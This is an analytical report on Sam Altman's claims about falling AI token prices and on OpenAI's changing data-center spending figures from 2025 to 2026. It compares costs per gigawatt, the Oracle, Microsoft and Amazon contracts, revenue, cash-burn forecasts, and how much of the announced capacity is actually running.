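In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. This refers to what customers pay for a fixed level of ability, not for the newest model.

Altman's example was a drop of about 150 times in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. The list prices fell by only four to six times, from $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at launch to $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Altman was probably thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost $0.15 and $0.60, or 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.

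Altman's general claim of a tenfold yearly fall in price is better supported than his example. In March 2025 Epoch AI published data on how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen on six tests. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions fell by a factor of about 40 a year. Tenfold is near the bottom of the range, so Altman's number was cautious if anything. The fastest declines were the most recent and may not last. Test scores can also exaggerate the declines if small models do better on tests than in ordinary use.

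Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes compute costs as "plummeting" while total spending climbs, because usage is growing faster than costs are falling. Customers also move to better models, which can cost more, as GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI's own inference spending rose from about $2 billion in 2024 to more than $8 billion in 2025. By June 2026, Altman was calling the cost of tokens "a huge issue" (Morales, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*).

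## Data-center commitments and spending targets

Altman's largest figures are for data centers that mostly don't exist yet. OpenAI's plans went from $500 billion in January 2025 to $1.4 trillion that October, then to about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in a presentation that July. Much of the variation may come from changes in what the figures cover.

### The figures in order

In January 2025 Altman announced Stargate at the White House, a $500 billion data-center project with the cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and other partners. He said it would provide 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan* (2025). *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* reports that the plan was for 20 data centers over four years.

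That August, at the dinner where he called OpenAI profitable on inference, Altman told reporters that the company would soon spend "trillions of dollars" building data centers. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, took the remark from a Verge reporter who was there. Altman gave no exact amount or date, so the remark can't be compared with other figures.

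Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure in a livestream on October 28, 2025, as the cost of about 30 GW. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week* reported that he called it a total cost of ownership in a post on X the next day. That term normally means the price of equipment plus the cost of running it over its useful life. *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR and about $1.4 trillion* (Bort, 2025) quotes his November 6 post that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion" over eight years. The November post added the eight-year period, and "looking at commitments" is looser than saying that OpenAI has made them.

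None of the 2026 totals comes directly from Altman. In February, OpenAI reportedly told investors that its target was about $600 billion by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) described a 25 percent increase. The $856 billion figure, which the Financial Times reported in September, comes from a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal.

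| Date | Amount | Period | Whose figure | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion for 10 GW | 4 years | Altman and partners | $125 billion |
| August 2025 | "Trillions" | Not stated | Altman, quoted by a reporter | None |
| October and November 2025 | $1.4 trillion for about 30 GW | 8 years | Altman's own posts | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | 5 years, to 2030 | Press reports | $120 billion |
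| July 2026 | $750 billion | 5 years, to 2030 | Press reports | $150 billion |
| July 2026, reported in September | $856 billion | 5 years, to 2030 | Company presentation, seen by the press | $171 billion |

The averages make the totals easier to compare, but they are poor forecasts for any one year because spending is supposed to rise steeply. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, the figure Brockman gave in testimony, the $856 billion plan leaves an average of about $200 billion a year for the next four years.

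An even larger figure, $12.5 trillion, sometimes appears next to these, but it is The Information's own calculation. In September 2025 the publication reported that Altman had an internal target of 250 GW by 2033, and it multiplied that target by $50 billion per GW.

### Cost per gigawatt

Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 GW gives about $47 billion per GW, and Stargate's $500 billion for 10 GW gives $50 billion. The best independent check is Epoch AI's work on data centers, which uses satellite images, permits and hardware prices.

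A "gigawatt" can mean the power that reaches the computing equipment, called IT power, or the power of the whole facility, including cooling. Companies are inconsistent about which they announce. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a typical data center at $44 billion per GW of server power, with $30 billion for the computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The cost is closer to $30 billion per GW of facility power.

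Those are construction costs, while Altman's figure was for ownership. Epoch AI also estimates that owning and running a 1 GW data center costs $8.5 billion a year, or $42.5 billion over five years, including electricity, maintenance, taxes and the cost of capital. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven, so the total over the chips' life is between $39 billion and $49 billion.

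| Estimate | Cost per GW | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate | $50 billion | Announced investment |
| Altman, October 2025 | $47 billion | Total cost of ownership |
| Epoch AI, typical site | $44 billion | Construction and hardware, per GW of IT power |
| Epoch AI, typical site | About $30 billion | The same, per GW of facility power |
| Epoch AI, yearly model | $42.5 billion | Five years of owning and running, per GW of IT power |
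| Altman's aim | $20 billion | Five-year life of the equipment |

Altman's $47 billion per GW is about 10 percent above Epoch AI's five-year cost, which is close for estimates this rough. If his 30 GW refers to facility power, the $47 billion looks high.

The agreement with Stargate's $50 billion per GW is weaker evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* traces the roughly $1 trillion total that circulated in fall 2025 to about 20 GW of deals, multiplied by OpenAI executives' estimate of $50 billion per GW. Altman's $1.4 trillion may have been calculated the same way. If so, dividing it by 30 GW only gives back OpenAI's own estimate of the cost per GW.

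The $20 billion aim also comes from the October livestream, where Altman said he would like OpenAI to be able to add a gigawatt every week and to get the cost down to "like $20 billion over that five-year lifecycle," as quoted in Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. At that price, 52 GW a year would cost about $1 trillion, compared with $2.4 trillion at $47 billion per GW. Altman added that OpenAI was "not committed to this yet," so none of this spending counts toward the $1.4 trillion.

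The price per gigawatt shows little sign so far of halving. Foxconn, which makes AI servers, put the cost of data centers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. But newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI expects two Stargate sites in Texas, Abilene and Milam County, to each cost $38 billion per GW of IT power. Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). If chips keep improving at the usual rate, Milam should cost about $13,000 per H100-equivalent when it is finished around the end of 2028.

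### What a commitment covers

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is the largest whose terms are partly known. In July 2025 the companies agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank unveil 5 new Stargate AI data center sites*. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing. Oracle therefore has to provide most of the money up front and takes the loss if OpenAI can't pay. *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* puts the payments at $30 billion a year, half the $60 billion average implied by $300 billion over five years. The payments may start low and rise, or the two figures may describe different stages of the deal.

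OpenAI's cloud contracts are simpler purchases of computing. In October 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft. The investor Tomasz Tunguz also lists $38 billion with Amazon over seven years and $22.4 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave through 2029. Together with Oracle's contract, these come to about $610 billion, less than half of the $1.4 trillion. All the OpenAI deals on Tunguz's list total $1.15 trillion between 2025 and 2035.

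Some suppliers also invest in OpenAI. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, along with computing agreements with both companies. Amazon was putting in more than OpenAI had promised to pay it under the $38 billion contract. These investments make OpenAI's commitments easier to meet, but a supplier can lose both a customer and its investment if OpenAI's growth stalls.

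It is unclear how much OpenAI would owe if it withdrew from its commitments. TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman's $1.4T spending 'sell your shares' answer triggers widespread skepticism* (2025) pointed out that the termination clauses and any conditions tied to revenue are undisclosed. Some of the announced capacity was optional. When OpenAI described its Stargate sites in September 2025, it counted a "potential expansion" of 600 megawatts near Abilene. By April 2026, it had dropped the expansion and decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft had taken over a 900-megawatt site next door.

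At a BlackRock conference in March 2026, Altman said infrastructure was one of the hardest parts of the business because "you have to commit so far in advance" (transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

### Whether February 2026 was a cut

The $1.4 trillion figure covered eight years, while the later $600 billion figure covers five. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion would put $875 billion in the first five years. By that comparison OpenAI cut its plans by about 31 percent, although the total fell by more than half. Stan notes that the company presented the new target as a moderation.

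Spending the same amount every year is unrealistic, though. If OpenAI spent $50 billion in 2026, its spending would have to grow by about 34 percent a year to total $1.4 trillion over eight years. It would spend only about $490 billion of that by the end of 2030, so $600 billion would be an increase.

OpenAI's capacity target did not shrink either. In April 2026, a company graphic still showed a target of 30 GW by 2030, according to Carroll (2026), in *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030*. The same graphic put OpenAI's available compute at about 1.9 GW in 2025. If capacity grew steadily between those two points, it would grow 74 percent a year, and OpenAI would use about 51 gigawatt-years of compute from 2026 through 2030 (one gigawatt-year is one gigawatt running for a year). That compute would cost about $430 billion at Epoch AI's cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year, or about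 $680 billion at Oracle's price, which is about $13 billion per gigawatt-year if all 4.5 GW run for all five years.

OpenAI could have kept its whole 30 GW plan and still given investors a figure of $600 billion, as long as it pays for capacity while using it. A gigawatt that starts running in late 2030 adds almost nothing to spending through 2030, but its full cost belongs in a total cost of ownership. The February figure therefore probably reflected a change of period and definition more than a real cut. OpenAI may also have trimmed the plan, and it had an obvious reason to prefer a smaller number when investors were worried about the larger one.

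The increases that followed are harder to explain away, because the $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion figures all run to 2030. Part of the last increase could still come from a difference in definitions, since Stan points out that the February figure was for compute, while the presentation's $856 billion was for computing power and infrastructure.

### How OpenAI would pay

On the BG2 podcast at the end of October 2025, host Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, asked Altman how OpenAI, with a reported $13 billion in revenue, could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman answered that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion. Slashdot quoted him as then saying, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer."

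Altman then gave a more serious answer, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports* (Ma, 2025). He said OpenAI was making "a forward bet" that ChatGPT would keep growing, and that a cloud business, consumer devices and AI that automates science would bring in more revenue. When Gerstner suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about '27?" He also admitted that the plan could go wrong, although the risk he named was having too little compute to meet the revenue forecast.

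Altman's claim about revenue was wrong for the full year, since the audited accounts show $13.07 billion for 2025. He may have been thinking of the annualized rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year and which he expected to exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Gerstner's comparison was also a little unfair, because it set one year of revenue against eight years of spending. The eight-year total is more than 100 times 2025 revenue, but the yearly average of $175 billion is about 13 times. Closing that gap would still take very fast growth or outside money.

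Citi analyst Chris Danely estimated that gap from construction costs. According to an article reposted on SemiWiki, he assumed $50 billion per GW and concluded that OpenAI's capital spending would reach $1.3 trillion by 2030. The article warned that OpenAI might not have the capital. Citi's estimate is useful for judging how much money the whole build-out needs, but it overstates what OpenAI itself must raise by 2030, because Oracle, SoftBank and others pay for much of the construction and recover the cost over time.

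The July 2026 presentation gives a better idea of OpenAI's own needs. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* reports that the company forecasts revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a five-year total of $840 billion. The $856 billion for compute and infrastructure would slightly exceed that total. OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion in cash over the period. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, so it would need roughly another $156 billion by 2030, apart from any cash it already had. This estimate assumes that revenue grows almost tenfold in four years.

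The cash-burn forecast fell by $27 billion from about $305 billion in May, even though planned compute spending was rising. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction. When Oracle buys chips for a Stargate site, it spends the cash immediately, while OpenAI pays in installments, some of them after 2030. OpenAI may also have raised its revenue forecast at the same time, which would reduce the burn. The lower forecast is only limited reassurance, because OpenAI may still owe the money later.

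In late 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the company's finances, that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 80 percent above forecast and well over the $25 billion to $27 billion that capefearadvisors projected. It is also close to the $50 billion a year that Altman told his Stanford audience he didn't mind burning. But capefearadvisors expected a much larger burn in 2027, and the new two-year total of $85 billion is still within its projected range of $82 billion to $90 billion, so OpenAI may be spending the money sooner without spending more overall.

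### Announced and running capacity

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April 2026 that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029. Secured capacity is not necessarily running yet. That month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites with more than 9 GW planned, of which only Abilene was operating. Epoch AI first put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 GW, then corrected it to 0.3 GW a few days later.

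On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by November 1, bringing the site to 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 GW of facility power. That is about 8 percent of Stargate's 10 GW if the announcement meant IT power, or 12 percent if it meant facility power. The site cost an estimated $31.2 billion, about 6 percent of the $500 billion.

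OpenAI had about 1.9 GW available in 2025, or 6 percent of its 30 GW target, including capacity at data centers outside Stargate. Most Stargate sites other than Abilene should be finished around the end of 2028 if they keep to schedule. Abilene fell behind its own schedule. Building permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for its third and fourth buildings, but they were still offline in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026). Epoch AI thinks they started up in late May. Amazon began building a data center in Indiana for OpenAI's rival Anthropic at around the same time as construction started at Abilene, and the Indiana site had passed 1 GW by March.
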